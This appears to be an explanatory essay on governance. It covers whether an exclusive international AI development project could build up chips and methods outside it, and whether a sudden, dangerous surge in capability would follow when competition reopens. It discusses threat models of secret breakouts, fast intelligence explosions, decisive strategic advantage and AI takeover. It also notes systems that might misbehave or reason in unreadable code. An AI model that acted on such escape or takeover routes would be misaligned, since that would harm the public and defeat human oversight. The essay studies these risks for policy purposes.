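# Capability overhang from an exclusive international AI project, and the risk of a sudden jump when others may compete again

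## What an exclusive development phase is and what could build up during it

An exclusive development phase is a period in which only one international body may develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, while companies, universities and governments outside it may not. The attraction is that a developer with no close rivals can go slowly, stopping for some months when a system looks dangerous, and can more easily protect its models from theft. No such body exists. People who have proposed one describe in some detail how states would set it up and enforce the ban, but write much less about how the phase would end. While it lasts, those outside the body could accumulate chips, research ideas and money. If the ban then ended, many developers might use all of that at once, and AI could improve very quickly in many places. Researchers disagree about how likely such a surge is and how much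 harm it would do.

Developers build an AI model in a training run, a very long computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, whoever holds it. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI. An opening is the planned end of an exclusive phase, and a collapse is an unplanned end through breakdown or withdrawal.

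### Proposals for a sole developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would work in one highly secure facility. Signatory states would impose a moratorium on everyone else by forbidding training runs above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. They would make cloud companies enforce the limit, since those companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Narrow systems, such as programs that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was then among the largest in existence, and look for designs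 whose safety it could prove. It would expand them only after proving them safe, and without a proof it would stop building and wait.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more permissive design, with a draft treaty, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chip production such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The body would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and would fund training runs perhaps three or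 ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty allows exceptions. An outside developer in a member country could still train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the body approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This condition addresses the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes very fast. A related note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), recommends that an international project limit only the most dangerous capabilities and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Under rules like these, an outside company might have excellent AI for many purposes but still lack AI that speeds up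 its own research, whereas under MAGIC it would be far behind in all general capabilities.

An exclusive phase can also be partial. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a public-private partnership, led by the United States and its allies, that would not forbid private companies to train frontier models. Instead, chipmakers could sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and at some point only to the partnership. Outsiders would then be held back more by a lack of hardware than by a lack of permission, and they would have fewer of these chips stockpiled when the preference ended.

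### How the phase would end

The MAGIC paper contains no end date for the moratorium and no procedure for letting others resume development, so the members would have to work out any reopening later. Hausenloy and colleagues worried instead about how to keep the moratorium going, and proposed tracking chips, controlling exports and lowering the compute threshold as methods improve.

MacAskill's treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members must agree definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2043, for example, the deadline would still be 2045. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. MacAskill defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

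The members have to reach a new agreement by that date, but it need not end the exclusivity. They could renew the monopoly, loosen it or abolish it. MacAskill wants "at least a short-term monopoly" and leaves the rest open. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for a time limit on the grounds that the first AGI project might turn into something like a world government, and people would design its permanent rules better after more thought and with AGI to help them. Intelsat's history fits renegotiation better than opening the field to competitors. Governments signed its interim agreement in August 1964. The definitive one, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which created a permanent organisation, opened for signature seven years later. It entered into force in February 1973, according to SNAC's *International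 Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an archival record.

Partial openings could come sooner. MacAskill's body could vote, by a two-thirds share, to release the weights of a model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or pass its intellectual property to a private company. Either step would give outsiders frontier technology while the ban on large training runs stayed in place.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. Finke studies a cap on training compute that binds every developer, which is closer to a pause than to an exclusive project, but one of the warnings also applies here. If developers feel sure that a fixed-term agreement will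 lapse, they can spend its final months preparing. A company shut out by an exclusive body would have the same reason to sign chip contracts and hire researchers a year before the exclusive phase ends.

A collapse would give less warning than a planned opening. For withdrawal from a compute cap, Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Outsiders would have had less time to prepare, but there would be no agreed rules for what came next, and the body might break up, with members trying to take its models. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights, distributing the parts among the founding members and giving all their leaders access to kill switches in the data centres.

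A secret breakout is another separate case, in which one actor develops forbidden AI with hidden chips or banned methods while the arrangement still binds everyone else. It can cause the arrangement to collapse if others find out. But a breakout doesn't require competition to reopen or many actors to take part, so evidence that a treaty is easy to cheat on is not evidence that a surge would follow when it ends.

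### From hardware overhang to capability overhang

The worry about stored-up inputs predates these proposals. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is written. Thousands of similar systems would then follow the first almost at once. If the software came while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would at first be expensive and rare. A closely related idea is *Computing Overhang*, in which new algorithms suddenly use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did.

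Some people concerned about AI risk concluded from this that it was best to build the best AI possible at every moment, so that it always used much of the world's hardware and no reserve could accumulate. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this argument on the grounds that racing is suicidal while alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is so far from solved.

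Capability overhang extends the idea from hardware to everything a developer needs. It is the gap between the AI that outside actors have built and the AI they could quickly build with the inputs they hold. In the 2018 version, hardware can't be put to use until something is invented. During an exclusive phase, outside actors instead need permission to use their hardware, methods and money, and the date they will get it may be public. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the same phrase for something unrelated, the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people actually get from them. That gap can be wide even where nobody has any unused ability to build better AI.

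### Who would hold the chips, the ideas and the money

Cloud companies, AI companies and any state that had bought chips for permitted uses would hold most of the chips. When Hausenloy and colleagues wrote in 2023, most commercial buyers in the world could purchase AI chips, and nobody tracked where the chips went. But they cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, probably around thirty, could assemble enough for a state-of-the-art model. They expected that number to grow as capital flowed in and chips got cheaper. MacAskill's treaty would let member countries keep buying frontier chips. Many data centres that serve customers with permitted models during the phase could train larger models after it.

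Algorithmic ideas would be more widely dispersed. The exclusive body would have the best-tested ones, because it alone could try them at full scale. Academics and company researchers would have the ideas they had published, kept private or tested in runs below the threshold. The body would own the intellectual property, but its staff and, under MacAskill's plan, the contractor's engineers would also carry some of the knowledge in their heads.

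Capital belongs to technology companies, investors and governments, and it is the slowest of the three to turn into AI. Anyone who has only money when others may compete again must still build data centres and fill them with chips. Finke, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at twelve months. MacAskill's design would draw some of this capital into the project, since companies and individuals could buy non-voting shares in it.

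Chips and ideas multiply each other, and the way the body sets its threshold decides how much of the product stays unused. Take some invented numbers. An outside company may train with at most 10^27 FLOP. During the phase it gathers enough chips for a run of 10^28, and its researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a fifth of the compute. On opening day it can train a model that would have taken 5 × 10^28 FLOP by the old methods. If the threshold never moved, the company has already used the better methods in its permitted runs, so its best existing model is worth 5 × 10^27 and the stored-up gain is tenfold. Suppose instead that the body cut the threshold to 2 × 10^26 to cancel out the better methods. The company's best model is then still worth 10^27, and the stored-up gain is fiftyfold. (That is a ratio of compute. Fifty times the compute does not make a model fifty times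 as capable.)

So the stricter rule holds outsiders back more during the phase but leaves more for them to release afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, while MacAskill would let the body vary it in response to new methods.

### Catching up and going beyond

After the opening, an outsider's progress could bring it closer to the body's frontier or take it past that frontier. The company above, with the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, would make a very large jump by its own standards. If the body had trained at the equivalent of 10^29, the company would still be behind, and the world's frontier would not move. If the body had gone no further than 10^28, the company would pass the frontier by a factor of five.

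Catching up gives a known capability to more people, some of them careless or hostile, but the body has had time to study it and governments have had time to prepare. The danger is different if outsiders go beyond the body's frontier, because they would then have AI that nobody has examined. A large capability overhang makes fast catching up likely, but outsiders would pass the frontier only if their stock of chips and methods were also large compared with the body's own. MacAskill's plan to fund runs several times bigger than the market would is partly an attempt to be decisively ahead.

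### How an exclusive phase differs from a pause

Much of the argument about overhang concerns pauses, in which nobody may advance the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a pause, with limits on training and research that apply to everyone and are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The companies that led before a pause still lead when it ends. They have nobody to catch up with, so any surge that follows immediately takes them to capabilities that nobody has developed before.

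In an exclusive phase, the body keeps advancing while the others wait, so the first part of any later surge would repeat progress the body has already made. That part would be faster because outsiders know that the target can be reached, may have seen the body's models at work, and may get hold of its methods through theft, publication or departing staff. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that their proposed consortium, MAGIC, might learn to get the same capability from smaller models, and that if those techniques got out, others could apply them to the largest existing models and make them much stronger. Their remedies are vetting research before it is shared, non-disclosure agreements backed by prison, and clauses that forbid former staff to work on similar projects. On the other hand, an active body absorbs chips, money and talented people that a pause would leave idle. An exclusive phase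 can also become a pause with one designated developer, since MAGIC would stop if it failed to prove its designs safe.

The most detailed recent proposal in this area is *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It is an agreement among states that regulate their own companies, with no single exclusive developer. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's outline, *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They expect to find about 98.5% of the existing chips; the rest could be used for a secret breakout. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba go on training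 models under a capability ceiling that both states raise together, then hold for some years at about the level of the best human experts. AI research is public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Compute keeps growing, which is why Tom Davidson compares the plan to a store of dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the deal broke down, Plan A's companies would already be at the frontier, with published methods, whereas the companies outside a MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI would first have to get there.

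## The case that a large and dangerous jump would follow

Tom Davidson's comparison of Plan A to dry tinder is the fullest recent argument that restraint can make a later surge worse. Davidson, who writes for Forethought, published it in July 2026, the same month as the plan. In his analogy, the people of a city halt a fire outside the gates, then build enormous structures out of dry wood to help them study and guide it. If the fire gets in later, it burns through the city much faster than it would have at the start. Davidson is describing a pact that slows every developer and then collapses. A monopoly that ended on schedule would differ in several ways, but much of his reasoning about stored-up inputs could also apply to it.

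### What piles up during a slowdown

The feared jump is a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better methods alone and can continue without new data centres. The number of chips still affects the pace, because more chips can run more AI systems doing research and more of their experiments.

Plan A would stop this process just before it took off. From about 2030 the United States and China would hold back software progress and let AI improve mainly through more compute. Davidson agrees that this is probably safer, because developers could get more capability by running very large models that reason in readable text, instead of inventing smaller ones that reason in a numerical code no person can follow. But the added chips would also make an intelligence explosion faster if the deal broke down.

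The plan would hold software back in two ways. Companies would have to publish their new methods, so they would gain less from finding any. The Consortium, the international body that runs the deal, would also decide which published methods were too dangerous to use. In the discussion that accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a podcast host reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, accepts that software would have to be held back mainly by regulation. This matters for the overhang because banned methods would already be in public papers if the deal failed, whereas methods nobody had looked for would still have to be found. Davidson expects that a defector could use the whole backlog of banned methods almost instantly.

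Holding software back may also be hard while compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements in training language models gave a larger advantage over older methods when developers used more compute. This is moderate evidence that limits on algorithms will not work without limits on compute. A regulator might approve a method in 2031 because it made little difference, then find that it made a large difference on the computers of 2036. In an exclusive phase, this effect would both reduce and add to the overhang. Outsiders confined to small training runs would miss some methods that help only in large ones, but the methods they did have might help more after the opening than their tests had suggested.

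Ownership of AI compute would also spread. Davidson expects more and more companies and countries to gather enough chips and know-how during the 2030s for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion of their own. In the figures he takes from the plan, the United States' share of the world's AI compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

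### How much faster an explosion would go

Davidson starts from the growth of compute in the Plan A scenario. The AI Futures Project assumes that the world's stock of AI compute grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at the faster rate multiply the stock by about 126, which Davidson rounds to 100. One more year at that rate and six years at 0.2 orders of magnitude multiply it by about 80, which he also rounds to 100. The rounding errors cancel, so the world has about 10,000 times as much AI compute in 2040 as in 2030.

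He then uses an estimate, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Compute grows tenfold twice between 2030 and 2033, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. By 2040 compute has grown tenfold four times, and the factor is 5⁴ = 625. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute would take about fifteen days in 2033 and about fourteen hours in 2040.

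The fivefold figure is a judgment. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so the forecasters could not have measured how one responds to extra chips. Their figure implies a research elasticity of about 0.7. Research elasticity is how strongly the speed of AI research responds to more research compute; at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the speed. The results depend heavily on it:

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | A one-year explosion in 2033 (100 times the compute) | A one-year explosion in 2040 (10,000 times the compute) |
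|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Threefold | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Twofold | 3 months | 23 days |

So the claim that extra compute would speed up an explosion still holds with a much lower estimate, but the figure of "under a day" does not. Every row also relies on the response staying the same while compute grows 10,000-fold. A commenter on the Forethought essay doubted this, because an experiment that takes a week still takes a week with any number of chips.

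By the same rule of five times the speed for each tenfold rise in compute, a project with 1.5% of the chips would need about nineteen years to make the progress that a project with all the chips would make in one. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. The two estimates roughly agree, but they come from the same forecasters, so they don't confirm each other. They show why the forecasters worry much less about a few hidden chips than about a loss of control over the main stock.

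Davidson leaves out one complication. His factors come from the world's total compute, but an explosion happens inside a project, which has only part of it. If compute grew 10,000-fold by 2040 and ten times as many projects shared it equally, each would have 1,000 times as much as a project had in 2030. Each could then go 125 times faster, and a year would shrink to three days instead of fourteen hours. The more widely the chips spread, the slower each explosion would be, unless some projects merged or seized others' chips.

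### An unstable restraint and a worse race

Davidson sees two harms in this, and he thinks the first would appear while the pact was still in force. If a single project could run an intelligence explosion in secret, it might have superintelligence within a week and could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Because governments would know this about one another, one that feared a rival was about to start would be tempted to start first, even if it would rather that nobody did. In the late 2030s, on Davidson's numbers, it would have days to check whether its fears were justified, compared with perhaps months in 2030.

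The other harm comes if the pact fails anyway and the race resumes. The race would then be faster than if the countries had never made a deal, and more projects could join it. People would have less time to notice that a new system was behaving badly and fix it before it built its successor. Davidson thinks this would make the explosion riskier than the one Plan A was meant to prevent. The two harms also reinforce each other, since the worse a race would be, the more a government fears being second in it.

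Davidson also worries about who would win. China is now well behind the United States in compute and algorithms. Plan A would bring it close to level in both, so it would be in a much stronger position in any race that followed. Davidson considers this a real drawback but far from decisive. He thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance that China comes to dominate.

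### Why the same overhang matters more to some people than to others

Davidson concedes that how strong his argument is depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is without a pact. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can add at most one percentage point to that risk.

Someone who expects compute bottlenecks has much more to lose. On that view, AI systems that do research soon run short of chips for their experiments, so software progress slows and there is no software-driven explosion. The risk of extinction might be 10%. A pact that accumulated a vast stock of chips would remove the bottleneck and could cause a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

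These two people could agree about how many chips would pile up and how fast an intelligence explosion would go, and still disagree about whether to sign the pact. To use invented numbers, suppose the pessimist thinks the risk of disaster is 99% without a pact, 50% with one that lasts, and 100% with one that collapses. The pessimist should then sign unless the chance of collapse is above 98%. Suppose the other person puts those three risks at 10%, 5% and 50%. This person should refuse if the chance of collapse is above 11%.

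The same applies to an exclusive project. People who think uncontrolled competition is almost sure to end in disaster have little reason to reject a monopoly because of what might follow it. The overhang is a much stronger objection for people who think ordinary competition would probably turn out fine.

### Others who expect a surge

The AI Futures Project largely shares this worry. Davidson raised it with them when he read a draft, and he describes them as well aware of it. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project defends growth through compute over growth through algorithms only for a reversible deal, in which each side can destroy the other's chips if the deal fails. Without that threat, known as mutually assured compute destruction, they would have much less reason to prefer building more chips.

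*Introducing Plan A* lists the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. Another risk is that chips and algorithms keep improving until somebody can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, and inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do so. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

This worry is uncommon among the many reactions to Plan A, though. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, lists ten leading criticisms, including that neither government would agree and that the pace is too slow or too fast. The overhang is not among the ten, but appears later as an example of a rare objection, held by Davidson and Curt Tigges.

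One commenter on the Forethought essay has a similar fear, despite thinking that today's language models learn new deep skills too slowly to start an intelligence explosion soon. In the commenter's view, revenue from these models pays for the chips, and whoever finds a better kind of AI, perhaps a human researcher at some unpredictable date, will have all that hardware to run it on. If that is right, the danger from stored compute does not depend on the current kind of AI being able to improve itself.

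In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, and lists fourteen ways a pause could do harm. In one, AI development stops while hardware and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, the accumulated compute and methods lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been, and people have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

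Bostrom lists this argument among others and doesn't estimate the risk's probability or model it. The argument also doesn't apply to a pause that stops chipmaking and algorithm research as well. For many settings of his model, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which would leave little time for an overhang to build up.

His point about adaptation applies differently to an exclusive project. The project keeps building better AI, so the public could adapt gradually if allowed to use it. If the project kept its systems inside one secure facility, people outside would be as unprepared when others could compete again as they would be after a pause.

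The objection was already familiar in 2023, when the AI researcher Nora Belrose used it against the pauses being proposed. Most of these proposals did not restrict hardware research, because graphics chips have so many other uses that a ban would be politically difficult. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would become 16 times faster during a ten-year pause and 256 times faster during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and capabilities would jump. Belrose thought this dangerous because researchers learn to make AI safe by testing each system and correcting what goes wrong, and a jump would leave them little time for this.

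Belrose accepted that ending the pause gradually would reduce the jump but doubted that governments would manage to do so. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, which would put pressure on those inside to end it quickly.

Belrose's sixteenfold gain over ten years is much smaller than the 10,000-fold gain in Plan A, mainly because Belrose counted only improvements in hardware per dollar. Davidson counts the total stock of hardware in a scenario where governments encourage an enormous building programme. Under the fivefold rule, Belrose's figure would still make an explosion about seven times faster, shrinking a year to about seven weeks. But the most alarming numbers in Davidson's essay depend on a decision to keep building chips, and the members of an exclusive project might decide otherwise.

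### From a collapsed pact to a planned opening

Davidson's argument would apply to the planned end of an exclusive phase only if outsiders held a large stock of chips that they could use for AI research. World totals matter less here than in Plan A, because the exclusive body might own most of the chips. If an outside company had ten times as much compute at the end of the phase as at the start, the fivefold rule would give it five times the speed. It would need a hundred times as much compute to reach the twenty-five-fold speedup that Davidson calculates for 2033.

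Outsiders would also need AI that can do AI research. If Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, companies would already be running systems as good as the best human experts and could set them to work on AI research the same day. MacAskill's treaty would withhold this ability from outsiders. After the opening, they would have to develop it with human researchers and ordinary training runs, or get it from the body, before an explosion could begin. This delay would probably give governments some months of warning.

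They might not have that time if such AI arrived before the body did. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts his median estimate for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. If the body were founded after that, companies would already have such systems, and it would have to confiscate them or control their use. Any surviving copy could restart the process once the ban ended.

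The backlog of unused methods would probably also be smaller, because an exclusive body would keep its methods secret, whereas under Plan A every banned method is public. The backlog would be large only if the body failed to keep its secrets or chose to publish them when others were allowed to compete again.

The size of the body's lead would matter more than any of this. Davidson's worst outcome, in which a single project gains power over everyone else, requires that nobody already has something stronger. If the body had safely reached superintelligence, a company that made a year of progress in two weeks might still be far behind it. But if the body had stopped early because it could not prove its designs safe, as MAGIC might, outsiders would start nearly level with it, and Davidson's argument would apply almost in full.

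Finally, controls would have to end abruptly. When a pact collapses, inspections are likely to end with it, and each side has to guess what the other is doing. At a planned opening, members could lift the ban on large training runs but keep inspecting data centres, or keep banning AI that automates AI research. Governments would then have less reason to fear a secret intelligence explosion and less reason to start one first. However, a date known in advance would give outsiders time to prepare, and would also give any actor that expected to lose the race on opening day a motive to start early.

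## The case that the jump would be small

Davidson and Belrose both assume that developers could quickly turn a stock of chips and methods into better AI once they had permission. AI Impacts' 2023 post *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was new, is an early attempt to work out whether they could. It concerns a cap on the compute a company could use in one training run. According to the post, a cap leads to a burst of progress later only if it ends suddenly (or companies evade it) and companies can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Sceptics mostly doubt that they could catch up.

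The post compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that stops for three years jumps to the curve's current level when it restarts. In the other, the company resumes at its old rate and stays three years behind. The post's author thought the truth was somewhere in between but didn't know where. One way to judge is to ask how much worse a model of GPT-4's size would have been if it had been trained in 2018. If it would have been much worse, then a lot of the gain came from what people learned in the meantime, and under a cap they might not have learned all of it.

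*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the in-between position precise by modeling a single lab that pauses and then resumes. If compute does not grow during the pause, the lab resumes at its old speed and finishes late by the full length of the pause. If compute does grow, the lab passes the later milestones faster than it otherwise would have and makes up some of the delay. All the catching up in this model comes from compute growth, so the amount depends heavily on whether anyone would keep buying chips for AI they were not allowed to build.

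### Progress that pays for more progress

AI companies fund the next model partly with what the current one earns and partly with money from investors who expect the next one to earn more. A company banned from building frontier models loses some of both, so it buys fewer chips. Suppose a company's spending on chips would have doubled every year without the ban, from 1 unit to 2 and then 4, for a total of 7 units over three years. If the ban keeps its spending at 1 unit a year, it buys only 3. It still has three times as many chips as it had after the first year, so there is some overhang, but it has less than half the chips it would have had without the ban.

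AI Impacts lists several other loops of this kind. Good models attract researchers and keep existing staff from leaving, users' conversations with a chatbot provide data for training its successor, and AI tools speed up the research itself. Frightening capabilities might have the opposite effect by turning the public or governments against AI. According to the post, the loops favour progress on balance, so a company that loses some years of them is less likely to catch up fully.

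*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, applies this to every input at once. A pause would reduce demand for chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as software for very large training runs and the skilled teams who use it. Investors would then put less into chip research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. The author would find a sharp jump less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the rest grew as usual. But if all of them fall behind, developers have to rebuild them all, and some of that work has to happen in sequence. For example, upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

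Algorithmic progress might also slow. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expects this if a pause substantially reduces work on capabilities and the compute available for experiments, though he still counts overhangs among the ways that restraint could do harm. In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if the compute used in training runs stopped growing, because many methods depend on scale. That estimate is a guess, but the scenario closely resembles the position of outside companies during an exclusive phase, since they would spend years under a fixed or falling threshold.

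Companies also learn skills from frontier training that are hard to get any other way. AI Impacts gives the example that a company's 10^28 FLOP training run would go better if the company had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Nobody knew how much better. If this effect were extreme, extra compute would be almost useless in a run much larger than any the company had attempted before.

How much this matters in an exclusive phase depends on the threshold. Under MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP, an outside company that moved to 10^28 after the opening would be scaling up tenfold from runs it already knew how to do. Under the limit of 10^24 that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, the same run would be ten thousand times larger than anything its engineers had been allowed to try. A strict threshold would therefore leave a larger stored-up gain, but one that is harder to use quickly.

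### Why demand for chips might survive

Commenters on the 2023 essay raised several objections. One thought it implausible that a few companies training frontier models drive all the demand for AI hardware. More people would use existing models during a pause, and somebody would have to buy chips to run them. Another argued that a realistic pause would probably stop only the largest training runs. Most research would continue, and this commenter estimated that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. Smaller companies could also use the time to learn what the leaders already knew, so more of them would be ready to compete when the pause ended.

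The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the chip shortage of 2023. The essay's author took it as strong evidence that bottlenecks would persist after a pause. A commenter replied, much as Belrose had argued, that the same money would buy far more compute by the end of a pause. The author answered that manufacturers who were cautious about expanding during a boom would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut their orders. How far orders would fall depends on how much of the demand comes from training rather than from serving customers, because demand from serving customers is more likely to survive a ban.

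Chips bought to serve customers can also be switched to other work. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generator, to use the compute elsewhere. An outside company could do the same on the day it may compete again, although it would lose the revenue from the services it shut down. Some of these chips would be less useful than others. A comment on the AI Impacts post estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips but could run it on about eight. A company can therefore serve customers from many small, scattered groups of chips, which would be awkward to combine for one large training run.

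### Waits that more chips cannot shorten

In July 2026, a commenter objected to Davidson that a week-long experiment takes a week with any number of chips. Outsiders would therefore face this delay even if they had all the chips they wanted. During that week, researchers can work only from earlier results. To fit a year of progress into a day, developers would have to find workarounds for nearly all such waits immediately, with no time to test them.

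Suppose a ten-week research cycle has nine weeks of work that more chips and faster AI can speed up, such as writing code and analysing results, and one week of waiting that they cannot shorten.

| How much faster the nine weeks of work go | Length of the whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 weeks | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 weeks | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 weeks | 9.9 times |
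| Without limit | 1 week | 10 times |

The wait is 10% of the original cycle, so the whole cycle can never go more than ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists have used since 1967 to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. If a share *p* of the work can go *N* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*), which never exceeds 1 / (1 − *p*). The limit is much tighter when most of the work can't be sped up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on computer hardware design, gives an example in which AI makes a fifth of the work twenty times faster and the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster.

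Davidson's figures require fixed waits to be very short. For an explosion to go 25 times faster, they can take up at most 4% of the original year, or about two weeks. For it to go 625 times faster, they can take up at most 0.16%, or fourteen hours. AI is already doing the research in the year he starts from, so most of the easy time savings have probably been made. In the table above, once the work is ten times faster, the wait takes up more than half of each cycle, so speeding up the work any further makes the cycle less than twice as fast.

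*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed three AI agents as they carried out whole research projects, and found that running experiments took 67–83% of the time. If none of that time could be shortened, making everything else instant would speed up the projects by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. But this overstates the limit, since faster chips do shorten many experiments. The projects were also small, averaging between four and thirteen hours, so they are weak evidence about training runs that last for months. When the researchers gave one of the agents much more powerful chips, its scores fell slightly on average, and they concluded that compute was not holding it back.

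The longest wait is probably the training run itself. Davidson had studied this in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If training runs still took about three months when AI took over AI research, he thought an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months. Under one set of assumptions, retraining lengthened the explosion from five months to sixteen. These results seem to conflict with a fourteen-hour explosion, but the 2025 model held compute constant. With a hundred times as many chips, a 100-day run could in principle take one day, if developers could divide the work among all the chips. Davidson noted that if they could not, retraining might slow an explosion by much more than he had estimated.

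Developers could shorten the wait in other ways. When they find a method that trains an equally good model with half the compute, they can use it to finish training in half the time instead of making the model smarter. They can also improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, discuss both methods in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and say it is unclear how far either can go. They found no direct evidence on how severely time-intensive steps would limit progress.

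Another reply is that even if waiting limits how often researchers learn something, they can still learn more each time. With a hundred times the compute, a project could run many more experiments in the same week, including variations it would otherwise have tried one after another. Teams also overlap tasks, such as writing code for the next experiment while the last one runs. But some work can't overlap, because an experiment designed to follow up a surprising result can't start until that result is known. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models of an intelligence explosion leave out how much of research has to happen in sequence.

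In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord uses "generation time" for the time that one AI system takes to produce its improved successor. He shows that capability can't head towards infinity by a fixed date, as it does in the most extreme models, unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stays at a week, each generation can still be much better than the last, but there are only 52 generations in a year.

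The calendar-time objection is strong against the fourteen-hour figure but much weaker against the general worry about a sudden jump. Even with the tenfold limit in the example, a year of progress would take about five weeks. According to the 2023 essay, an overhang would do most harm if developers used it up within months, because people would lose time to study increasingly powerful systems. Five weeks is well within that range. To expect a small jump, a sceptic must also rely on the arguments about money and skill, or believe that fixed waits take up far more than a tenth of the work.

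### When one body keeps advancing

These arguments were mostly about pauses, and an exclusive phase changes them. The argument about revenue becomes weaker for the chip industry as a whole. If the body sells access to better models every year, as MacAskill's proposed body might, customers will keep paying for AI and chipmakers will keep improving and expanding. Cloud companies might run the body's models for it, and would then own large numbers of chips funded by sales of those models.

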